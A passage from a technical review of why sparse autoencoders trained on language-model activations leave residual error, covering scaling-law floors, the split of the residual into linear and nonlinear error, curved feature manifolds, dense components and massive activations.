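Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers asked about different latents. Leask and colleagues asked what fraction of a large dictionary was new, while Peng and colleagues asked what fraction of a small one survived. Both fractions can be high, because if 71% of 4,096 latents persist at a width of 131,072, they make up only about 2% of the larger dictionary.

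The same arithmetic applies when SAEs are trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose find that the share of matching latents falls as SAEs grow, and conclude that larger SAEs diverge. In the power-law case, the recovery principle also guarantees that this share falls, even though the number of recovered features rises. The studies also agree that common latents are more reliable, so most of the evidence on both sides fits a core of latents that recur across seeds and a long tail that changes.

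Researchers still disagree about whether wide SAEs eventually separate features that narrower ones combine. Peng and colleagues expect latents like "Einstein" to break up once the width and k are large enough. In their Gemini SAEs, the latents that best detected word beginnings with "a", such as "ap" and "ad", had a median cosine with one another of 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. They may have lost a shared "a" component. Leask and colleagues kept the number of active latents at about 35 to 44 while increasing the width 128-fold, so their larger SAEs may have combined features because too few latents could be active. Repeating the meta-SAE test with a higher L0 would check this.

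A higher k may not improve agreement between seeds, though, since it made TopK SAEs agree less on both Pythia-160M and GPT-2. Embedding models may also be easier than the layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test.

A wider autoencoder won't solve the problem if some of the network's variables occupy a plane or larger subspace with no preferred directions. Peng and colleagues argue that single-direction features can produce patterns that look like this when their activity is correlated. If that explanation is wrong for some variables, even common latents could change from run to run, and researchers would have to compare the subspaces instead.

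## Measuring and splitting the residual

Wider SAEs leave a smaller residual, but each increase in width helps less than the one before. Researchers can only extrapolate how much would remain at unlimited width. To find out what the residual consists of, most use a 2024 regression method that splits it into "linear" and "nonlinear" error, terms that are easy to misread.

### The floor is an extrapolation

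Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 until their error stopped improving, then fitted one formula to the results. In terms of the width m and the number of active latents k, it is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k}\; m^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term is a power law that shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width, so it is the floor, which is 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. With 16 million latents, the formula gives a total FVU of 0.30 for k = 32 and 0.23 for k = 128, so the constant already makes up at least two thirds of the error. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches n.

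Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, but they suggested that unstructured noise could produce one. Their control experiment, which Shi and colleagues describe, supports this suggestion. Error scaled as width to the power −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 Small, but as width to the power −0.04 on Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Making an SAE 64 times wider would therefore cut the error by 66% on the activations but only 15% on the noise. Over any practical range of widths, an error component that shrinks this slowly is hard to tell from a constant.

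Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to public SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million, the width of the widest SAE in the collection. The error above the floor halves each time the SAE becomes about nine times wider, and getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 47 million latents.

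No SAE in the fit comes close to the estimated floor of 0.186, so the evidence for a floor is a slight bend in the curve. A pure power law through the fitted values at 16K and 1M would give 0.261 at 131K, where the fit with a floor gives 0.251. The two curves diverge beyond the measured range, and the pure power law drops below 0.186 at about 7.5 million latents. With only seven widths, and L0 values that are close to 60 but not identical, a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence for a claim about unlimited width. Training budgets in this collection also vary with width, which could explain some of the bend.

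Shi and colleagues point out that the known bounds on interference between features concern linear readings of feature strengths and don't imply any minimum error for an SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

### Regressing the residual on the activation

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the residual a linear map could predict from the activation itself. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct those more easily. The method has three steps:

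1. Run the SAE and compute the residual $x - \hat{x}$ for every activation.
2. On 150,000 activations, find the matrix B and offset c for which $Bx + c$ best predicts the residual. This prediction is the linear error, and whatever it misses is the nonlinear error.
3. Measure both parts on the remaining activations, and repeat for SAEs of different widths and sparsities.

The split might be informative because missing features would tend to produce linear error, while mistakes in the code would tend to produce nonlinear error. For example, suppose the SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The residual then contains the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute exactly from the activation. Now suppose the SAE has the right latent, but its threshold is too high. If the feature has strength 0, 1 or 3 equally often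 and the latent responds only above 2, the residual is 0, 1 or 0 respectively. A linear function of the feature's strength explains only 4% of the variation in this residual.

The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. It explained less for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. A separate regression predicted only the residual's squared length and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Predicting the length is easier because it requires one number per token instead of thousands.

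For the first pair of percentages, Engels and colleagues calculated R², the share of variance explained, separately for each coordinate and then took the average. Shi and colleagues observe that this average isn't the share of the residual's total variance that the regression explains. Suppose the residual has two coordinates, with variances 9 and 1. If the regression explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the average is 50%, but the share of total variance is 82%. If the two percentages are swapped, the average is still 50%, but the share is 18%. Engels and colleagues' summary that about half of the error vector is predictable therefore doesn't mean that half of the missing variance is predictable.

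In the middle layers they studied most closely (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model), Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs with similar L0 became wider. For layer 20, they drew it as a flat line at an FVU of 0.122. Combining this value with the fitted curve for total FVU shows how much of the error is nonlinear at each width.

| Width | Total FVU | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
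|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| 1M | 0.219 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

All of the improvement from extra width comes from lower linear error. The same pattern held for individual tokens in a sample of 100, where the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. Large SAEs also have high error on much the same tokens as small ones, so multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's squared error well.

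The nonlinear error is flat with respect to width only in some layers. In four other layers of the two Gemma models, it fell somewhat as width increased, although fewer SAEs were available there and the trend is uncertain. It also fell when more latents could be active.

### What nonlinear error measures

Nonlinear error sounds like a part of the activation that the network represents nonlinearly. The algebra of the regression rules out such a direct reading. The residual is $x - \hat{x}$, and a linear map predicts x from x perfectly, so the only thing that can defeat the regression is $\hat{x}$. If $L(x)$ is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the activation, then

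$$\text{nonlinear error} = -\big(\hat{x} - L(x)\big).$$

The nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of its input, with the sign reversed. Principal component analysis has no nonlinear error, however much of the activation it leaves out, because its reconstruction is linear.

A missing feature can contribute to either part. Take two equally common features that point in opposite directions along one line, are never active together, and have strength 1 when active. An SAE with a latent for only the first reconstructs positive activations and returns zero for negative ones. Its residual consists entirely of the second feature, which is sparse and has its own direction. Yet when both features are rare, the regression explains only half of the residual's variance, and the other half counts as nonlinear error. A missing feature is also split between the two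 parts, though not necessarily in half, whenever its direction overlaps with those of learned features, as many must in superposition.

Linear error can come from shrinkage as well as from missing features. An SAE that shrinks every activation x by 10% leaves a residual of 0.1x, which is linear in x but caused entirely by the SAE. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether shrinkage explained their result. If it did, the predicted residual would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5. Shrinkage may therefore account for some of the linear error, but not most of it.

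Shi and colleagues point out that the split is defined relative to a linear predictor and identifies predictable structure, not features. Arguing where each part comes from requires a model of the residual.

### Three possible sources

Engels and colleagues proposed such a model. They assume that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, though imperfectly. If feature i has direction $d_i$ and strength $z_i$, and the SAE uses $\hat{d}_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ instead, the residual is

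$$x-\hat{x} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} z_i d_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} \;+\; \text{dense component} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\big(z_i d_i-\hat{z}_i\hat{d}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

Introduced error covers everything the SAE gets wrong about features it has learned, whether their directions or their values.

To connect these terms with the regression, we also have to assume that introduced error can't be predicted linearly from the activation, and that the unlearned features and the dense component occupy a subspace perpendicular to the learned features. The regression would then recover the unlearned and dense terms exactly and leave only the introduced error. In the table above, the part of the linear error that shrinks with width would be unlearned features, the 0.064 that remains at unlimited width would be the dense component, and the constant 0.122, nearly two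 thirds of the floor, would be introduced error.

The second assumption can't hold exactly. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions at each layer, and 16K learned directions almost certainly span all of them, which leaves no perpendicular subspace. As a result, some of the unlearned and dense terms end up in the nonlinear error, which is then only an upper limit on introduced error. If the first assumption fails, as it does for shrinkage, some introduced error counts as linear and makes the dense component look larger than it is.

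Engels and colleagues tested the method on data where they controlled all three terms. They treated one SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, as activations and passed them through the same SAE again. They removed latents from the dictionary to simulate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the new activations to simulate a dense component, and added noise to the output of the second pass to simulate introduced error.

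The method separated the two kinds of noise well. Across noise levels, the noise in the activations had a correlation of 0.98 with the estimated dense component and 0.14 with the estimated introduced error. The noise in the output had correlations of 0.10 and 0.90 with the same two estimates. On this basis, the paper attributes the nonlinear error on Gemma mostly to introduced error.

Part of this success follows from the experiment's design. The regression takes the activation as input, so it can account for noise in the activation. Noise added to the output afterwards is independent of that input, so the regression can't predict it, and it has to end up in the nonlinear error. Real introduced error is a fixed function of the activation, so it may be more predictable than the added noise. The experiment shows that the method works when its first assumption is true, but doesn't test that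 assumption.

Another version of the test, which used random directions, failed. Engels and colleagues summed vectors drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, about 100 at a time, and left some directions out to imitate unlearned features. With no noise of either kind, the nonlinear error should have been zero however many directions they removed. Instead, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together formed a parabola as they removed more directions, and was lowest at an intermediate number. They suggest that random vectors lack some structure that SAE directions have.

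Overlap between directions is enough to produce such a curve. Suppose the removed features carry a share q of the variance, the others carry 1 − q, and both are spread evenly over all dimensions. A linear map can't tell which features an activation came from, so the best it can do is predict that a share q of every activation is missing. Its prediction is qx, and the variance it leaves unexplained is

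$$(1-q)^2 q + q^2(1-q) = q(1-q).$$

This is zero when nothing is missing and when everything is missing, and it peaks at 0.25 in between. Unlearned features can therefore create substantial nonlinear error without any introduced error.

Unlearned features probably don't make up the whole residual on Gemma. If the residual consisted only of unlearned features in random directions, the formula would give a nonlinear FVU of 0.21 at 16K latents and 0.17 at 1M. The measured value was lower and didn't fall with width. Real features are presumably easier to separate than random ones, which would make the successful version of the test more relevant. But that version used directions an SAE had already learned. The directions it hasn't learned may overlap more, which could be part of why it hasn't learned them.

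### Do the two parts behave differently?

If the two parts have different sources, they should differ in other ways. Engels and colleagues first tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts each part's squared length. When features are perpendicular and each always has the same strength when active, a linear function predicts the squared length of an activation x perfectly. This function is the inner product of x with the sum of all feature directions, each multiplied by its strength $s_i$. Each active feature contributes $s_i^2$, and the total is the squared length of x. Predictions were almost perfect for whole activations, good for the linear error and notably worse for the nonlinear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error isn't a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features. However, the comparison favours the linear error, which is a linear function of the activation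 by construction.

Next, they trained a new SAE on each part of the residual left by a 16K SAE, whose two parts were roughly similar in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error ended with an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences go in the predicted direction, but they are small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that part isn't pure noise. The linear error also didn't behave like a collection of sparse features that more latents would capture, since an SAE trained only on that error left more than half of its variance unexplained.

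The two parts of the residual also affected the language model's predictions about equally. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose. Adding either part back reversed roughly as much of this increase as its size would suggest, perhaps slightly more for the linear error.

If nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, one obvious source is the amortisation gap, the extra error from computing codes in a single pass. In the most informative test, Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver related to matching pursuit, using the same number of active latents for each token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They suggest that the solver mainly corrected simple mistakes such as shrinkage, which count as linear error.

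A greedy solver may miss the best code, so this doesn't rule out the encoder, but it does make two other sources more likely. The learned directions may be wrong, for instance through absorption or hedging, which no solver can repair. Or 60 active latents may be too few, so the SAE has to drop some features it has learned. Which features it drops depends on what else is active, and a linear map can't predict that. The second explanation would fit the finding that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises.

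Experiments on synthetic data give direct evidence that SAEs can learn dictionary columns with the wrong directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA, a fast version of the repeated shrink-and-correct update described earlier. The new codes were at best modestly better than the encoders' codes, and at every penalty strength they were far worse than codes computed with the true dictionary. Correcting the lengths of the dictionary columns made no difference, so the error was in their directions. A better solver helped a great deal in earlier synthetic-data experiments by Nelson and colleagues, but those experiments started from dictionaries that were already nearly right.

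Finally, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the layer-20 residual in Gemma 2 from other parts of the network. The layer-20 activation is the sum of the layer-19 activation and the outputs of an attention block and a feedforward block. Linear predictions from other SAEs' reconstructions of these three terms explained 6 to 10% of the whole residual and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because one is partly a function of the other. By the identity above, the nonlinear error is part of that reconstruction, so a high figure is expected.

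### Training on one kind of text

Some of the linear error may consist of features too rare for a general SAE to learn. If so, training on text from one field should reduce it, because features that are rare overall can be common there. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same widths.

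The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their residuals were also less linearly predictable, as would be expected if SAE residuals contain missing rare features. Many of the medical SAEs' latents had specific medical descriptions, such as infectious mononucleosis or loss of taste, while the comparable Gemma Scope latents often responded to common words like "often" and "used".

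O'Neill and colleagues conclude that specialised training leaves a smaller and more purely nonlinear residual, but their measurements of nonlinear error are harder to interpret. They report that this error was higher for the medical SAEs, and they define it as a fraction of the activation's variance, not of the residual, so it grew even though the residual as a whole shrank. Training a different SAE on the same layer wouldn't enlarge an unlearnable part of the activation, but it could easily enlarge the nonlinear part of the SAE's output.

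The study can't show whether the nonlinear error is constant across widths, because the target L0 on the 9B model rose with width, from 20 to about 650. It also compares specialists with generalists in the specialists' own field. A set of specialised SAEs might cover more rare features than one general SAE with the same total number of latents, but that would need a direct test.

### Does every layer have the same floor?

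The original scaling fits covered one layer each. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extended them to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Error varied widely with depth. In the 9B model it rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, dipped, and rose sharply at the end. The benefit of extra width also varied, peaking in the first layers and again about five sixths of the way through the network. At that second peak, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that the GPT-4 formula gives for k = 50. This match is reassuring because the networks and SAE designs are different.

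Most layers in the collection, though, have only two widths in common, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a slow power law from a faster one with a floor. At layer 20, the fit with a floor has an exponent of 0.317, but a power law without a floor, drawn through the values at 16K and 1M, has an exponent of only 0.084. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at just six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers where the activations had more local degrees of freedom and lay on more strongly curved surfaces. This is consistent with an explanation based on curved structure, but with only three layers per model, unrelated rankings would agree in both models by chance about one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and leave open whether the floor would persist at unlimited width.

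### When one direction dominates the variance

FVU itself can conceal most of the residual. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction carries a share w of the variance, the FVU splits into

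$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the reported FVU is close to (1 − w) times the FVU for everything else. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The reported FVU understated that error by a factor of about 890. Vompa's figure of 99.9% for Qwen3-4B, a model from the same family, may have the same cause. That would help explain why replacing activations with their reconstructions still harmed the model's predictions.

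This problem mostly doesn't affect the Gemma Scope results. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside the first component with the total for several public collections, and the median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Before they removed tokens with extreme values, it was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Much of the difference comes from how the data is prepared. For one GPT-2 SAE, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations but 1.03 after centring each activation and scaling it to a standard length. Gao and colleagues used that scaling on GPT-4 as well, while Zaher and colleagues dropped the most extreme tokens and divided by squared length instead of variance. The floors in these papers are therefore fractions of different quantities, so comparing them directly can mislead.

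Massive activations also enlarge the residual. On the tokens where they occur, SAEs with 64 active latents used about 63 of them to rebuild the first component. Delisle and Tan removed that component before training and added it back to the output afterwards. This is a one-dimensional version of the small dense channel that Engels and colleagues had suggested adding alongside the sparse code. The error in the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% on the other models they tested. Most of that error remained, so a single dominant direction explains only a modest part of it in most models.

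In the same experiments, as in the tests with known features, the size of the residual was of little use for judging the dictionary. TopK doesn't penalise large latent values, so it can reconstruct the first component from many different sets of latents, and each training run on GPT-2 learned a different one. Of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, only 6.4% on average had a match in another run. A small L1 penalty raised this to 94.9%, while the FVU outside the first component fell only from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

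## Possible causes of a residual that does not shrink

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve of error against width levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained. The network may have features that are too rare for any practical dictionary to learn, features that curve through several dimensions, or activity that isn't sparse at all. Its own computations may also add errors to the activations, or the SAE may have trained badly. These causes lead to different predictions about what happens when the SAE gets wider, has more active latents, trains on more data or uses a better encoder.

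### Rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. Suppose feature i is active with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, always at strength 1, and each new latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most. An SAE with m latents then learns the m most common features and leaves

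$$\sum_{i>m} p_i \;\propto\; m^{-\alpha}.$$

A pure power law has no floor, but it can look as if it has one when its exponent α is small. Over the widths measured on layer 20, a power law with an exponent of about 0.084 is hard to distinguish from a curve with a floor. That power law would need more than 10 billion latents to reach an FVU of 0.10.

Nobody knows α for a language model. Michaud and colleagues suggest using the exponents for how a language model's loss falls with its size, which earlier work put at 0.07 and 0.34. They also ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That inference looks mistaken. In their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, and the frequencies of an infinite list of features would have no finite sum. Either the slope steepens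 further down the ranking or, as they suggest, latents don't match features well enough for the comparison.

If rare features cause the residual, more latents should help only when the training data contain enough examples. A feature active on one token in 10 million occurs about 50 times in 500 million tokens. Training on text where such features are common should help much more. The medical SAEs described earlier did explain more variance on medical text than general SAEs of the same width. But medical text is also less varied than general text, so a dictionary of a given size covers more of it even if no feature is especially rare.

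### Curved features

Some variables don't fit on a single line. In 2024, Joshua Engels and others found that the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Researchers call this kind of feature, whose values lie along a curve or surface in several dimensions, a *feature manifold*.

A circle shows what this costs an SAE. Suppose the feature's values are evenly distributed around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has N latents in evenly spaced directions, with one active at a time. A point at angle θ from the nearest direction leaves a residual of length |sin θ|, and θ ranges evenly from −π/N to π/N. The average squared residual is

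$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}.$$

The variance of the circle is 1, so the mean squared error equals the FVU. It is 5% for 8 latents and 1.3% for 16, and it falls by about a factor of four each time the number of latents doubles. A curved feature therefore takes more latents to learn, but curvature by itself doesn't set a lower limit on the error. If two latents can be active at once, three evenly spaced directions reconstruct the whole circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them.

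Adding latents reduces the error much more slowly when the surface has more dimensions. On a surface with d dimensions, N latents are about $N^{-1/d}$ apart, so with one active latent the error falls as $N^{-2/d}$. Using 64 times as many latents would cut the error by 56% for d = 10 but only 15% for d = 50.

Curved features could also do harm indirectly, by taking latents away from rare features. When two latents can be active on the circle, the reconstruction is exact for any N of at least 3, but the average L1 norm of the code is

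$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. An L1 penalty thus rewards extra latents even when there is no residual left to remove. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly up to dozens of latents.

They then assumed that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has n latents. If β is greater than α, the number of features an SAE learns grows in proportion to its width, m. If β is smaller, the number grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so wider SAEs learn fewer features per latent. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The residual would then consist of rare features that the SAE failed to learn because the curved feature took up most of its latents.

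Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the activations vary in length. On spheres of six to eight dimensions where every point had the same length, β was about 0.05, below both of the borrowed estimates of α. When the lengths also varied, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent selects a stretch of the curve with a fixed threshold, which selects a wide stretch when the activation is long and nothing when it is short. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic. They also looked for the nearly parallel columns that heavy crowding would produce. SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had few, and in the one SAE they examined closely, every latent with a nearly parallel column had a dead latent as its nearest neighbour. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

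The best-studied curved feature is a count of the characters in the current line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this count to break lines in fixed-width text. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten follow the count. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two are active for most counts. Giving the model the six-dimensional average for a different count changed where it broke the line, so the model uses this curve. A linear map also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages lie along a curve.

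The ten latents reproduce the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Averaging removes any variation among activations with the same count, but there is no sign here that the curve leaves much in the residual. It has a larger effect on the number of active latents. In text like this, the count is present on almost every token and takes two or three latents to represent, so with a limit of 60 active latents, 20 such variables would use most of them.

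Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curves for days, years, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture.** The same small group of latents is active everywhere on the curve and spans it.
- **Shattering.** Separate latents each cover their own stretch.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping latents are active, and no small group is enough.

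On synthetic data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active. They shattered the shapes when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were. On Llama, SAEs with 64 to 256 active latents were in the diluted regime. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

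Dilution makes a dictionary hard to read but doesn't create residual. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, even if it organises that geometry badly. The curves found so far have few dimensions, and an SAE with enough active latents can fit them. Curves could account for a floor of 19% only if many of them competed for active latents or some had far more dimensions. The higher floors in more strongly curved layers, mentioned earlier, are consistent with this explanation, but the comparison covers only six layers.

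### Dense components

Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Gaussian noise as a control, using 32 active latents in 768 dimensions. As width increased, error fell far more slowly on the noise than on GPT-2 activations (exponents of −0.04 and −0.26, respectively). They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that pure noise is the least structured extreme.

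A counting argument shows why the exponent is so small. Any k latents span a k-dimensional subspace, and a dictionary of m latents offers on the order of $m^k$ of them. The chance that a random direction in n dimensions lies within squared distance ε of one such subspace is on the order of $\varepsilon^{(n-k)/2}$. The subspaces can't cover most directions unless $m^k\,\varepsilon^{(n-k)/2}$ is at least of order 1, so the error can't fall faster than

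$$m^{-2k/(n-k)}.$$

For k = 32 and n = 768, the exponent is 0.087, about twice what Gao and colleagues measured. For one active latent in a plane, it is 2, as on the circle. Dense noise and a curved feature that fills many dimensions therefore scale in the same way, and there is no sharp boundary between them. With the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B and 60 active latents, the exponent is 0.034, so making an SAE 64 times wider lowers the limit by only 13%. The limit would look like a floor at any feasible width, although it keeps falling slowly.

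The limit also falls more slowly as n grows with k fixed. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed k, and that their error fell more slowly with width. Larger models presumably have more rare features too, so these results fit either explanation.

A dense component confined to a few dimensions is much easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, since one pair of opposite latents per dimension is enough. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite weights.

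Sun and colleagues tested whether these dense latents were an artifact of training. They removed the subspace the latents span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

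Some dense latents have identifiable roles. Several track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing its direction changes that uncertainty. Sun and colleagues can explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that others are blurred mixtures of sparse features.

The work shows that activations contain dense variables, but the ones it describes are already in the dictionary, so any dense activity in the residual must be harder to represent. The most likely reason is that it occupies more dimensions than the SAE has spare active latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if the dictionary's columns are perpendicular, TopK captures at most a share of order (k log r)/r of a component that varies equally in r dimensions. For example,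 the 32 largest of 768 independent Gaussian values, by magnitude, account for only about a quarter of the total sum of squares.

Activating more latents should reduce a dense residual, but slowly if the residual has many dimensions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 latents on captions from an image dataset. Raising the number of active latents, k, from 32 to 128 lowered the residual from 0.28 to 0.20 for Gemma 3 1B, but only from 0.30 to 0.27 for F2LLM-4B, an embedding model. The floor in the GPT-4 formula falls by only 11% for the same change in k. A gradual decline suggests many dimensions rather than a few dense variables, though many sparse features competing for the k active latents could also produce it. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens in a text are harder to reconstruct and suggest that more features are active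 there, in which case a fixed k would be too small.

A more direct approach is to give the SAE a small dense channel alongside its sparse code. Engels and colleagues propose this without testing it, and point to work by Abiy Tasissa and others on dictionaries for data that combine sparse and dense parts. The one-dimensional version described earlier made a large difference on only one of the models tested. A larger channel would reduce the residual even on purely sparse data, because it captures the directions in which the data varies most. A useful test would therefore compare it with an SAE that instead has as many extra active latents as the channel has dimensions.

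### Errors from the network's own computation

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store, and they may use shared neurons for this as well, which is called *computation in superposition*. Shi and colleagues report that, for some families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the results.

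If a network has too few neurons to give each computation its own, each result can contain small errors. Suppose a neuron detects "A and B" by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are 1 when the features are present. The neuron also has a weight of 0.3 on a third feature, C, because another computation uses it. When A and C are active without B, the neuron outputs 0.3 instead of zero. This error does little harm if later layers ignore small values. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold above 0.3 ignores it too, so the 0.3 ends up in the residual.

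Errors that depend entirely on which features are active would look like dense noise when many of them add up. A wide enough SAE could learn a latent for each common combination of features, but 4,096 features form 8.4 million pairs, so the residual would shrink slowly as the SAE widened. Some of this residual should also lie along the directions of inactive latents, which random noise would favour only by chance. The experiments on Gemma don't isolate errors of this kind, so their share of the residual is unknown.

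### Magnitudes and layers

SAEs treat a vector's direction as the identity of a feature and its length as the feature's strength. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and others found an exception in recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks stored the token at each position at a different scale. Engels and colleagues mention this as one kind of structure that their dense term could include.

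In an onion representation, a token's position is encoded by the scale of its direction. If token A has direction u and token B has a perpendicular direction v, the sequence AB might become u + 0.1v, and BA might become 0.1u + v. An SAE with latents for u and v reconstructs both exactly, although neither latent identifies a token in a particular position. If a threshold removes the smaller value, the residual contains only 1% of the squared length but all the information about the second token. Onion representations can leave important information in a small residual, but they are a poor explanation for a large one unless the scales are close together. If the scales differed by a factor of 2 instead of 10, the second token would account for 20% of the squared length. The evidence for onion representations comes from small synthetic tasks, not language models.

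A network can also spread a variable over several layers. An L1-trained SAE activates a latent only if its value would exceed λ/2, half the penalty weight. A feature with strength 0.3λ in each of four layers would not pass that threshold in any of them. Its combined length across the four layers would be 0.6λ, so an autoencoder that reads them together, with the same penalty, could learn it. In the earlier finding, SAEs on neighbouring parts of the network predicted 6 to 10% of a layer's residual, which suggests that some of the information, but not most of it, can be recovered elsewhere.

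A variable that many parts of the network help to compute can still have a sparse representation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many attention heads each contribute a piece of the character-count curve because no single head produces enough variation, yet the curve occupies six dimensions and ten latents describe it. Conversely, one component could write a dense vector in a single step. An SAE's residual at one layer does not show how many parts of the network produced the activation. It also does not directly show that the representation is dense, because a badly fitted SAE leaves a residual on sparse data too.

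### Failures of fitting

Only shrinkage from an L1 penalty sets an exact lower bound on the residual. The penalty reduces each active latent by λ/2, so k perpendicular active latents leave a squared residual of kλ²/4, however wide the dictionary is. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders avoid this shrinkage.

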